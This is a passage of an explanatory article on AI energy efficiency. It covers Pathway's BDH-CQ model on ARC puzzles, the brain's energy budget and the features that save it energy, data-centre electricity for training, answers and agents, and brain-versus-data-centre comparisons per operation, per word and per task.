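Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna can also write, program and answer questions. A specialised model can be much cheaper than a general one whatever its architecture, so a transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, would be a much better baseline than Luna. Live Science also notes that many models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1, and a model that is cheap at a score of 29.5% may not be cheap at 90%.

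BDH-CQ's errors suggest that it often only partly learns a rule. On ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles with three test grids each, it solved all three grids in 96 of 160 puzzles. In an almost identical run, it solved all three grids in 95 puzzles and only one or two in another 52. These scores may be too high, because ConceptARC was part of the training data.

The model failed on some of the new puzzles that Pathway generated after training. When its examples had up to four bars, it sorted five bars by height almost perfectly but sorted eight correctly in only one of 24 attempts. In a follow-up test, adding an example with eight bars raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model made no errors when copying a pattern to more places than in its examples, so how well it generalises depends strongly on the type of rule.

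Pathway replies that BDH-CQ's low cost leaves room for a larger model and more rounds of reasoning. In its tests, accuracy rose with more effort, from 21% at the lowest setting to 27% and then 29.5%, while the lowest setting saved only 22% of the cost. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues in an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), that putting reasoning into words is inefficient and that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience. If she is right, BDH-CQ's advantage should grow on long tasks, which ARC puzzles do not test.

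Engdahl and colleagues write that early pretraining experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like those of transformers and preserve latent reasoning. They give no benchmark scores for these larger models. Matching the scaling of transformers would not by itself make a general model cheaper. The saving would have to come from replacing long written reasoning with a smaller amount of internal computation. Pathway plans to build a full language model on this design and to try the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, according to Live Science.

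## How does the brain spend its 20 watts?

Pathway's design, like many other proposals for cheaper AI, borrows loosely from the brain. The brain gets nearly all of its energy from burning glucose with oxygen and stores very little, so its glucose uptake gives a good estimate of its power. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median uptake of 77 milligrams per minute in young adults, or about 111 grams a day. A gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so this uptake supplies about 20 watts.

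Other estimates are slightly lower. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 17 watts, and *The blood-brain barrier* gives a range of 15 to 20. The whole body uses about 100 watts on average (Olin-Ammentorp, *More than MACs*, 2025), so the brain, which makes up only 2% of the body's weight, accounts for about 20% of its energy use. In infants, the brain's share of energy use is close to 50% (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?*, 2025).

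Cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. They lose nearly half the energy as heat in the process, so 20 watts of glucose provides about 10 watts of ATP. Published energy budgets use both measures.

### The cost of a nerve impulse

A neuron spends energy even when it is silent. Pumps in its membrane push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in, which keeps the inside about 60 millivolts more negative than the outside. This voltage is the resting potential. An impulse, or spike, then goes through these steps:

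1. Signals from other neurons raise the voltage until sodium channels open. Sodium rushes in and briefly makes the inside positive.
2. The sodium channels close and potassium flows out, which makes the inside negative again.
3. The impulse travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to its synapses, the contacts with other neurons.
4. Some of the synapses release a transmitter, usually glutamate. It opens channels in the receiving neurons, so sodium enters those cells too.
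5. Pumps in all the cells involved push the sodium back out, using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

The impulse itself runs on energy that the pumps stored in advance, and most of the cost comes from restoring the ions afterwards.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these costs for rodents. They calculated how much sodium a neuron needs to change its voltage and multiplied the result by four. The factor came from the giant axon of the squid, where sodium and potassium flow at the same time and partly cancel each other out. Later measurements found much less overlap in mammals. Neurons in the rodent cortex, the brain's outer layer, take in only 24% more sodium than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the budget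 accordingly:

| Share of signalling energy | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulses | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% |
| Other, mainly releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The correction lowers the estimated energy use of the impulse itself from 384 million ATP molecules to about 119 million, enough to pump out about 360 million sodium ions.

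Neither column includes housekeeping, the work of keeping cells alive and in good repair. Estimates of its share of the brain's total energy use range from 25% to 50%. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), Engl, Jolivet and colleagues blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal skeleton took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making lipids took 18%. These shares may be smaller in adult brains, which are no longer growing.

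Human neurons are larger than rodent neurons and have more synapses. Lennie scaled up the original rodent figures to a neuron with 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release transmitter when an impulse arrives. On these assumptions, each impulse uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. The glucose needed to make that ATP contains about 370 picojoules of energy, less than a third of what a processor needs to fetch 64 bits from external memory.

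### Why most neurons are silent

Lennie used this energy per impulse to estimate how often cortical neurons can fire. The human cortex has about 19 billion neurons and produces 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. About half of these power the sodium pumps, which use 1.3 × 10²¹ to maintain the resting potentials of neurons and their support cells. That leaves 0.39 × 10²¹ for impulses, enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

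A neuron sending a strong signal fires much faster, for example 10 impulses in 200 milliseconds. The energy budget allows only one neuron in 312 to fire at that rate at any moment, even if all the others are silent. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 impulses per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second it would use more than the whole body.

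The figure of 0.16 impulses per second is uncertain because it depends on the small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining the resting potentials took 10% less energy, the rate that the energy supply could sustain would rise by a third. Using the corrected sodium figure from Howarth and colleagues would raise it to about 0.22, and Lennie got 0.94 by combining assumptions that all favour a higher rate. The rodent budgets assume 4 impulses per second, but rat cortex uses glucose about three times as fast as human cortex and needs less energy for each impulse. All these averages are far below the 100 impulses per second that a single neuron can briefly reach.

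As a partial check, brain scans show that glucose use in the human visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that this increase would supply enough energy for one neuron in 63 to be strongly active, or one in 25 if the neurons were already firing fairly often in the dark. Even a busy region therefore seems to use only a few per cent of its neurons at once.

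### Hard thinking takes little extra energy

Concentrating on a task raises the brain's total glucose use by only about 5%, according to Jamadar and colleagues. That is about 1 watt, so an hour of hard mental work uses roughly a quarter of a gram of extra glucose. *The restless brain* credits the finding to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues, who observed it more than 50 years earlier.

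During a task, energy use can rise much more in the regions involved than in the brain as a whole, while it falls in regions that are more active at rest. In one brain-imaging experiment, starting an easy task considerably changed the pattern of activity and glucose use, but making the task harder changed it only slightly.

Most of the baseline goes to upkeep and to activity unrelated to the current task, such as consolidating memories. Some of this activity probably helps the brain respond quickly. In regions involved in thinking, a neuron receives inputs from around 10,000 others, and some of them are almost always active. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that these inputs keep the neuron's voltage fluctuating just below its firing threshold, so a small additional signal can make it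 fire. Jamadar and colleagues argue that a brain with much less background activity would use less energy but be slow to start a task.

### Communication and computation

The budgets above divide energy by biological process, but Levy and Calvert (2021) divide it by function in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

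*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on Levy and Calvert's study, defines communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. In the study's model, each neuron estimates something from its inputs and encodes the result in the time between impulses. Firing and transmitter release count as communication. The model predicts that a neuron processes the most information per joule when it needs about 2,000 incoming signals to fire, which is close to the number Levy and Calvert derive from biological data.

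The 35-fold ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation and what counts as communication. In the revised rodent budget, the receptors on receiving neurons use half of the signalling energy. If all of that were counted as computation, because a neuron collects its inputs through these receptors, computation would take more energy than communication.

Computer chips also use much more energy moving data than doing arithmetic, as described in section one. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation takes about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

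### Energy-saving features that AI models partly share

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues look for lessons in the brain's architecture, signalling and learning. Listing energy-saving features is much easier than measuring how much each one saves. Wang (2026) writes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that the reasons for the brain's efficiency remain unclear. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* points out that features that save energy may also have evolved for other reasons.

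**Sparse activity** has the best support, because impulses use so much energy that only a small part of the cortex can be highly active at once. This may be one reason why attention is limited. Theoretical models cited by Lennie suggest that the most energy-efficient code uses between 1% and 4% of neurons at a time. Mixture of experts is a fairly close counterpart in AI. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, although a busy server still has to read many more of them from memory. Neurons also use energy when they are silent. Lennie estimates that maintaining resting potentials takes 38% of the cortex's energy, about three times as much as impulses.

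**Slow, noisy components** save energy because reliable signals take more energy to produce. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* explains that a digital chip needs a clear voltage gap between 0 and 1, whereas the brain tolerates much weaker signals. The study of thalamocortical synapses found that the receiving side of the synapse transmits the most information per unit of energy, and that limited energy could also explain why many synapses often fail to release transmitter. But Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, stresses that neurons' low power also limits how fast and precisely they can signal. AI developers similarly save energy by storing numbers with fewer bits, as in K3's 4-bit parameters, although the chip still carries out each operation reliably.

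**Short wiring** reduces the energy the brain uses for communication. Most connections in the brain are local, and the layout of its regions appears to keep total wiring length low. The few long connections run mainly between highly connected hubs, which use more energy than other regions and may be more vulnerable to neurodegenerative disease. *Beyond scaling* compares this arrangement to sparse attention and mixture of experts, which also limit long-range connections. The comparison is loose for sparse attention, because the selected keys and values still have to travel from memory to the processor.

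**Prediction** could save energy if the brain passed on only the differences between what it expects and what it senses, a theory known as predictive coding. Jamadar and colleagues caution that much of the research on how brains balance energy use and performance relies on models rather than experiments. The brain must also spend energy maintaining its predictions. Language models predict too, but a standard transformer does as much computation for an obvious next word as for a surprising one. Speculative decoding comes closer to predictive coding by having a smaller model draft the next tokens, but the large model still has to check every one.

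### Features with no close counterpart

**Memory stored where it is used** may be the most important difference. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to passing signals, so the brain doesn't have to fetch its parameters from a separate memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits each. The largest of the 170 AI chips and systems in his comparison held 288 gigabytes. An AI server makes up for slow memory by batching requests from many users, while the brain is efficient at handling one task for one person. But the brain can't answer thousands of people at once, and its memory needs constant power. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) puts the energy use of a synapse in the primate cortex at 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, including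 its share of signalling. A new model architecture can't remove the separation of memory and processor by itself, although some new chips are designed to.

**Learning that changes few connections** would save energy because strengthening, growing and removing synapses uses a lot of it. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for the size of the saving is weaker than for sparse firing. The brain can also use new information immediately, without a separate training phase, though lasting skills may take days or months to develop. Training a transformer usually changes all its parameters, which then stay fixed when the model is used.

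Chiel and colleagues write that artificial networks generally ignore short-term plasticity, the changes in synapses that last only 10 to 100 milliseconds. Linear attention narrows this gap with the brain slightly, because the matrix in a linear-attention layer also changes quickly. Those changes don't alter the model's parameters, and they are lost when the text ends unless the server saves them.

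**Background activity** has no real equivalent in a language model, which does nothing between requests. Toyoizumi and colleagues hypothesise that keeping energy use nearly constant may save the brain energy overall, because useful work during rest could reduce what it needs to do when active. Keeping a model running between requests would save energy only if the extra work reduced the energy needed for later answers.

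Chiel and colleagues also list glial cells and the complex shapes of neurons among the features missing from AI. Some of these would be pointless to copy. For example, glial cells supply neurons with fuel and clear away debris, which chips don't need. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, are a more promising model because they can process signals locally before the neuron fires. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes adding similar branches to artificial networks so that they move less data.

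## How much electricity do AI data centres spend on training and on answers?

AI companies publish very little about their energy use, whereas physiologists can measure the brain's directly. Most figures for training runs and answers are estimates, and they often differ because they include different equipment.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives from the grid as high-voltage alternating current. Transformers lower the voltage, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip reduce the voltage to about one volt. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. The chips turn nearly all the rest into heat too, so the building also needs power for cooling.

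Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual measure of this overhead. It is the building's total electricity divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) gives a global average of 1.56, which means that 36% of the electricity never reaches the computers. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as turning energy into tokens, reports that the best sites achieve 1.08 or 1.09, an overhead of about 8% of their electricity.

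Estimates based only on GPU readings can be far too low, because a server's ordinary processors, memory and network equipment also use power. In tests for *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips averaged 1,406 watts while running a coding agent, and about 44% of that did not show up in the GPU readings.

### Arithmetic and data movement

NVIDIA's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. The newer B200 uses about 0.5 picojoules per operation, based on the efficiency listed in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). The B200 figure uses half the advertised speed, because the advertised speed assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

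Shorter numbers need simpler circuits, so a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. The B200 therefore uses about 0.25 picojoules per operation for 8-bit numbers and 0.12 for 4-bit numbers. Sharma's values for these two formats imply about half as much energy, but they don't seem to fit NVIDIA's specifications.

Fetching data still takes far more energy than arithmetic, as it did on the older chips in section one. A B200 reads up to 8 terabytes per second from its memory. If it draws its full 1,000 watts while doing so, it uses 125 picojoules per byte. The transfer itself takes less, because this figure includes everything else the chip is doing, but the operator pays for all the electricity. By this measure, fetching a 16-bit (2-byte) parameter can take 250 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition that use it take 1 picojoule.

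For the 70-billion-parameter model from section one, fetching the parameters would take up to 17.5 joules per token for a single user and about 0.18 joules per token in a batch of 100 users. The arithmetic would take 0.07 joules per token in both cases. These figures leave out the KV cache.

*Position* lists measurements on H100s for models of about 65 billion parameters:

| Set-up | Requests per batch | Joules per token |
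|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters | 8 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit parameters | 8 | 1.2 |
| Compressed KV cache | 24 | 1.1 |

The calculation above gives 3.4 joules for the first row, since an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. It also suggests that a compressed cache helps by leaving room for three times as many requests. Sharing the parameters among them would by itself reduce 3.5 joules to about 1.2. But the measurements come from different studies with different software, so the close match may be partly luck.

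Running a model at lower numerical precision can use more energy when the chip processes few requests at once. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the GPU energy of 46 models for the ML.ENERGY benchmark in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. With 8 to 16 requests per batch, the 8-bit versions of models used a median of 30% more energy than the 16-bit versions, because converting between formats took extra work and small batches left much of the chip's capacity for faster 8-bit arithmetic unused. With 65 to 256 requests per batch, the 8-bit versions used 11% less energy.

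### The electricity for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 16 times the estimate for Llama 3 70B in section one. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, so the run takes 70 million chip-hours. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which covers its share of the server, network and cooling, gives

70 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 98 gigawatt-hours.

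A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and draw 140 megawatts.

Newer chips use less electricity for the same computation. Like the H100 calculation, the table below assumes 40% utilisation and total power of twice the chip's own.

| Chip and number format | Picojoules per operation at peak speed | Gigawatt-hours for 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.7 | 98 |
| B200, 16-bit | 0.5 | 69 |
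| B200, 8-bit | 0.25 | 35 |
| Rubin R200, 4-bit | 0.06–0.11 | 8–15 |

Rubin is NVIDIA's 2026 chip, and its range depends on whether the advertised speed assumes that the chip can skip zeros. Even 15 gigawatt-hours is probably too low, because some steps in training need more than 4 bits and a faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data. Sharma suggests 10¹² FLOPs per joule as a realistic average for 2026, including cooling and idle time, which gives 28 gigawatt-hours.

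Few published figures are available for comparison. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took more than $5 million of electricity. At 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $5 million buys 50 to 100 gigawatt-hours. That amount is roughly consistent with the H100 estimate, because GPT-4 probably needed fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs but was trained on older chips. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours for about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about four times as much energy per FLOP as in the H100 calculation.

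A developer also uses electricity for experiments, failed runs and running the finished model, which is called inference. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues report that Meta reserves 70% of its machine-learning data centres for inference, and that Amazon's cloud business attributes up to 90% of the cost of machine-learning computing to it. Both figures cover machine learning in general, so the split for large language models may differ.

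### The electricity for one answer

Google has published the most detailed figure for a commercial chatbot. The median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. This includes electricity for the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. Counting only the chips processing prompts gives 0.10 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what it covered. A few very long requests would raise an average but hardly affect a median, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

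Independent estimates are similar. Lavista Ferres, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, describes a Microsoft calculation based on how fast H100 servers produce tokens, which gives a median of 0.34 watt-hours for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, adjusted 134 published estimates to cover the whole server and the building's overhead. After this adjustment, five independent estimates for the default models of chat services agreed within a factor of 1.8. An often-quoted 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours is about ten times too high for these systems.

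| Task | Watt-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat response, open models (Chung and colleagues) | 0.05 | GPUs only, at their most efficient settings |
| Median Gemini prompt (Google) | 0.24 | Servers, idle machines and cooling |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI) | 0.34 | Not stated |
| Response with reasoning, open models (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 | GPUs only, at their most efficient settings |
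| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 (range 1.1–34) | Servers and building, mostly modelled |
| Task for a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 | Servers and building, estimated from tokens |
| Coding session (Bahi) | 321 (range 41–1,200) | Servers and building, estimated from tokens |
| One developer's day with coding agents (Bahi) | 2,150 | Servers and building, estimated from tokens |

Part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.24 watt-hours exists because the two figures count different equipment. In Google's measurement, the AI chips used 58% of the electricity. If the same share applied to the open models, a chat response would take about 0.09 watt-hours in total. The rest of the gap could come from larger models, longer prompts or servers that are less busy than in the benchmark.

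### Batch size, output length and hidden reasoning

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) fits the energy of a batch of requests with a simple formula:

energy = fixed part + (number of output tokens × energy per decoding step).

The fixed part includes reading the prompt. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches, which spread each step's energy over more tokens, cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. But longer texts raise the energy of each step, which limits the gain.

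Memory often determines how large a batch can be. On a single H100, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could run batches of at most 64 requests. On two H100s, it could run batches of 2,048 and used less energy per token, even counting the second chip's power.

Reasoning makes answers longer and batches smaller. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B on one B200, both for ordinary conversation and for solving problems with reasoning:

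| | Conversation | Problems with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

The response with reasoning had 11 times as many tokens as the one without, and each token took about twice as much energy. With 128 requests per batch in both cases, a reasoning token took 1.5 times as much energy, so the rest of the difference comes from the smaller batch used with reasoning. A smaller KV cache could therefore save energy as well as memory, by allowing larger batches.

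Services often hide the reasoning and show only a short answer, so users can't easily tell how much energy the reasoning took. In tests by the AI Energy Score project, 40 open models used on average 30 times as much energy with reasoning as without it (Fortune, 2025). A small version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts without reasoning and 7,626 with it, about 150 times as much.

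The highest estimates for single answers may be unreliable. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a modelled figure of 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a high level of reasoning. That is 81 joules per output token, about 260 times what Qwen3 32B used with reasoning. GPT-5 is probably much larger, and the 1,500 tokens may not include hidden reasoning, which could explain some of the gap, but the method used to estimate the energy may also be wrong. Nine of the ten values behind Bahi's figure for reasoning answers come from the modelling study that produced this estimate.

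Energy use also depends on the type of model and the chip. Qwen3's dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.6 times as much energy per token as its mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more than the dense model because it had to run on more GPUs. At the same speed limits, the newer B200 chip used a median of 35% less energy than the H100, with results ranging from 82% less to 53% more.

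### Why agents use so much more

Agents resend a long history at every turn. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose median request had 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. Prefix caching supplied about 93% of the context, so the server processed only about 5,000 new input tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents in its tests used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as multi-turn conversations about code. By Bahi's figures, a coding agent's task takes about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. The energy ratio may be lower because much of an agent's input comes from the cache. The agent figures in the table are rough because they rely on a few analysts' usage logs and on assumed values for the energy per token.

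A small model on a consumer device can use much less. In *AgentStop* (2026), a Qwen3 coding model with 3 billion active parameters used an average of about 3 watt-hours per failed task. By contrast, the server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* ran only one agent, so its energy use was not shared among several users. At its average power of 1,406 watts, which includes periods of low GPU use, it would use 234 watt-hours every ten minutes.

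### How much of all data-centre electricity is for AI?

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average power of 55 gigawatts. Spencer Jones (2026) reports this total from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The IEA also projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies that they used about 155 in 2025, roughly a third of the total. Bahi cites a similar estimate from the research company Gartner, that servers built for AI account for 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. Both figures only approximate AI's share, because AI-focused sites do some other work and ordinary data centres run some AI.

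AI's share of data centres' electricity use is growing quickly. In 2025, electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres and by 50% at AI-focused ones, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in total by 2030, and that AI-optimised sites would account for about 75% of the increase. Those sites would then use about 540 terawatt-hours, slightly more than half of the total. An earlier report, IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, attributed only about half of the growth to accelerated servers, which run most AI. That figure excludes the cooling and other equipment that AI sites also need.

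Short chat answers account for very little of this electricity. If a billion people each sent ten short requests a day at 0.34 watt-hours per request, they would use 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the 155 terawatt-hours. A hundred training runs of 98 gigawatt-hours each would add about 10 terawatt-hours, and 100 million agent tasks a day at 150 watt-hours each would add about 5.5 terawatt-hours a year. The rest presumably includes experiments, video generation, recommendation systems, business use and idle capacity, but the companies don't publish a breakdown.

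Kauf (2026) similarly says in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* that the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The IEA's projections therefore depend on uses that need much more electricity, such as agents. They also assume that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment will slow construction.

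## Is a brain more energy-efficient than a data centre?

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre may need hundreds of megawatts. These figures alone don't show which is more efficient, because efficiency is work done per unit of energy, and the two do very different amounts of work. Unlike a brain, which serves one person, a data centre can answer millions of people at once. Arguments about AI still often rely on the contrast in power. Chiel and colleagues, for example, point out that the brain uses less than a millionth as much power as the world's largest supercomputer.

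The 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2025 could power about 2.8 billion brains for a year. To tell which is more efficient, we would also need to know whether data centres do more or less work than 2.8 billion people could.

The answer depends on the unit of work. The brain uses less energy per elementary operation, while a language model that many people share usually uses less per word. On a professional task that takes several hours, the two use broadly similar amounts. Training a large model takes as much energy as raising thousands of people, but millions of people can then use the model.

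### Energy per synaptic operation

Artificial networks imitate a synapse by multiplying a number by a parameter, so one way to compare brains with chips is to count synaptic events and arithmetic operations. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that the brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses and that each neuron fires 0.7 times per second on average:

0.7 × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

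Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in this comparison do fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach that level. Olin-Ammentorp thinks the gap could close within about a decade.

Sharma estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as a data centre. This differs from Olin-Ammentorp's result partly because Sharma assumes that chips perform 1 trillion operations per joule in real use, including cooling and idle time, whereas Olin-Ammentorp uses published hardware ratings. More of the difference comes from Sharma's higher estimate of the brain's computation, which is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 14 to 140 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure. The top of that range includes signal processing in dendrites and slower chemical signalling, as well as impulses that cross synapses.

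The table shows how many times more operations per joule the brain does under each combination of assumptions. It uses Sharma's peak figure for NVIDIA's B200 chip, about 4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros.

| | Chips in real use | B200 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp's count for the brain | 3.5–35 | 0.9–9 |
| Sharma's count for the brain | 50–5,000 | 12–1,250 |

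Even Olin-Ammentorp's narrower count is uncertain. Lennie estimates that neurons in the cortex fire only 0.16 times per second. If all the brain's neurons fired at that rate, it would do 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule. But chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts a synaptic event as one. Counting each synaptic event as two would double the brain's figures in the table's first row.

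The brain is therefore probably still more efficient by this measure, but nobody knows by how much. Chiel and colleagues accept that its exact efficiency may remain unknown until researchers define a biological equivalent of the FLOP. The number of operations is also a poor measure of useful work, since a mixture-of-experts model can give the same answer as a dense model using far fewer.

### Energy per word

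People in conversation speak about 200 words per minute, with most between 100 and 300. A brain running at 20 watts therefore uses about 6 joules per word, with a range of 4 to 12. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with Chung and colleagues' measurements of 12 language models, assuming two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy per word.

Assuming two tokens per word overstates the models' energy use per word, because English averages closer to 1.33. The number of users affects the result much more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured the electricity a complete server used while running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. The table shows these results, and one measurement by Chung and colleagues, in joules per word. The lower figure in each range assumes 1.33 tokens per word and the higher one assumes two.

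| | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B in conversation, large batches, GPU only | 0.15 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 27-billion model, busy server | 0.92 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Human speaker, brain only | – | 4–12 |
| 27-billion model, one mathematics problem at a time | 29.8 | 40–60 |
| 27-billion model, one coding agent | 58.4 | 78–117 |

The busy server handled up to about 20 requests at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect of batching with a simple formula, in which *b* is the number of requests in a batch:

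energy per token = *m* + *k* ÷ *b*.

Here *k* is the energy needed to load the model's parameters, which all the requests share, and *m* is the additional energy for each request. With one user, *b* is 1 and that user's tokens account for all of *k*. The brain uses no energy to load parameters, so it needs no batching. If the server's power and the speed of each request stayed the same, the 27-billion-parameter model would need 7 to 10 simultaneous requests to match the speaker's 6 joules per word.

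The low energy per word therefore depends on many people sharing the server. A person with a private copy of this model on this server would use 7 to 10 times as much energy per word as a brain does, although a smaller model or a mixture of experts would use less. Very large models may use more energy per word than a speaker does, even when many people share them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites 0.36 to 7.2 joules per output token, depending on model size, which is about 0.5 to 14 joules per word.

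Hidden reasoning can also reverse the result. Qwen3 32B's average response with reasoning took 2,192 joules. If the user sees only a 200-word answer, that is 11 joules per visible word. The answer would have to be 365 words long to match the speaker's energy per word. Reasoning does not always add so much. When *Where Does the Energy Go?* compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off, thinking increased the token count by 75% on competition mathematics and 21% on easier problems, while energy per token hardly changed.

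The figure of 6 joules per word leaves out the time people spend thinking before they speak. A brain uses 2,192 joules in just under two minutes. So for difficult questions, the time a person needs to find the answer is a better basis for comparison than the speed of speech.

### Ten bits per second

Speech is slow compared with what the brain takes in. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people produce or absorb useful information at only about 10 bits per second in a wide range of activities. An advanced typist, for example, writes 120 words per minute. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

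2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

At 20 watts and 10 bits per second, a brain uses 2 joules per bit. The figure of 10 is only an order of magnitude, because estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. One estimate for speech in 17 languages is 39.

These rates count only differences that affect the result of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, so dividing the brain's power by sensory input instead of typed output gives 20 billionths of a joule per bit, 100 million times less.

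According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Sauerbrei called the result for conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. This is a serious limitation of any comparison based on words, because it leaves out the brain's work in seeing, balancing and controlling the body, while a language model's server can use all its energy for text.

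### Energy per finished task

Comparing complete tasks avoids the problem of how to count words and hidden reasoning. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which require products such as spreadsheets, presentations and reports. They estimated that a subset of 220 tasks would take them an average of 404 minutes each. In that time, a brain uses 135 watt-hours and a whole body at 100 watts uses 673.

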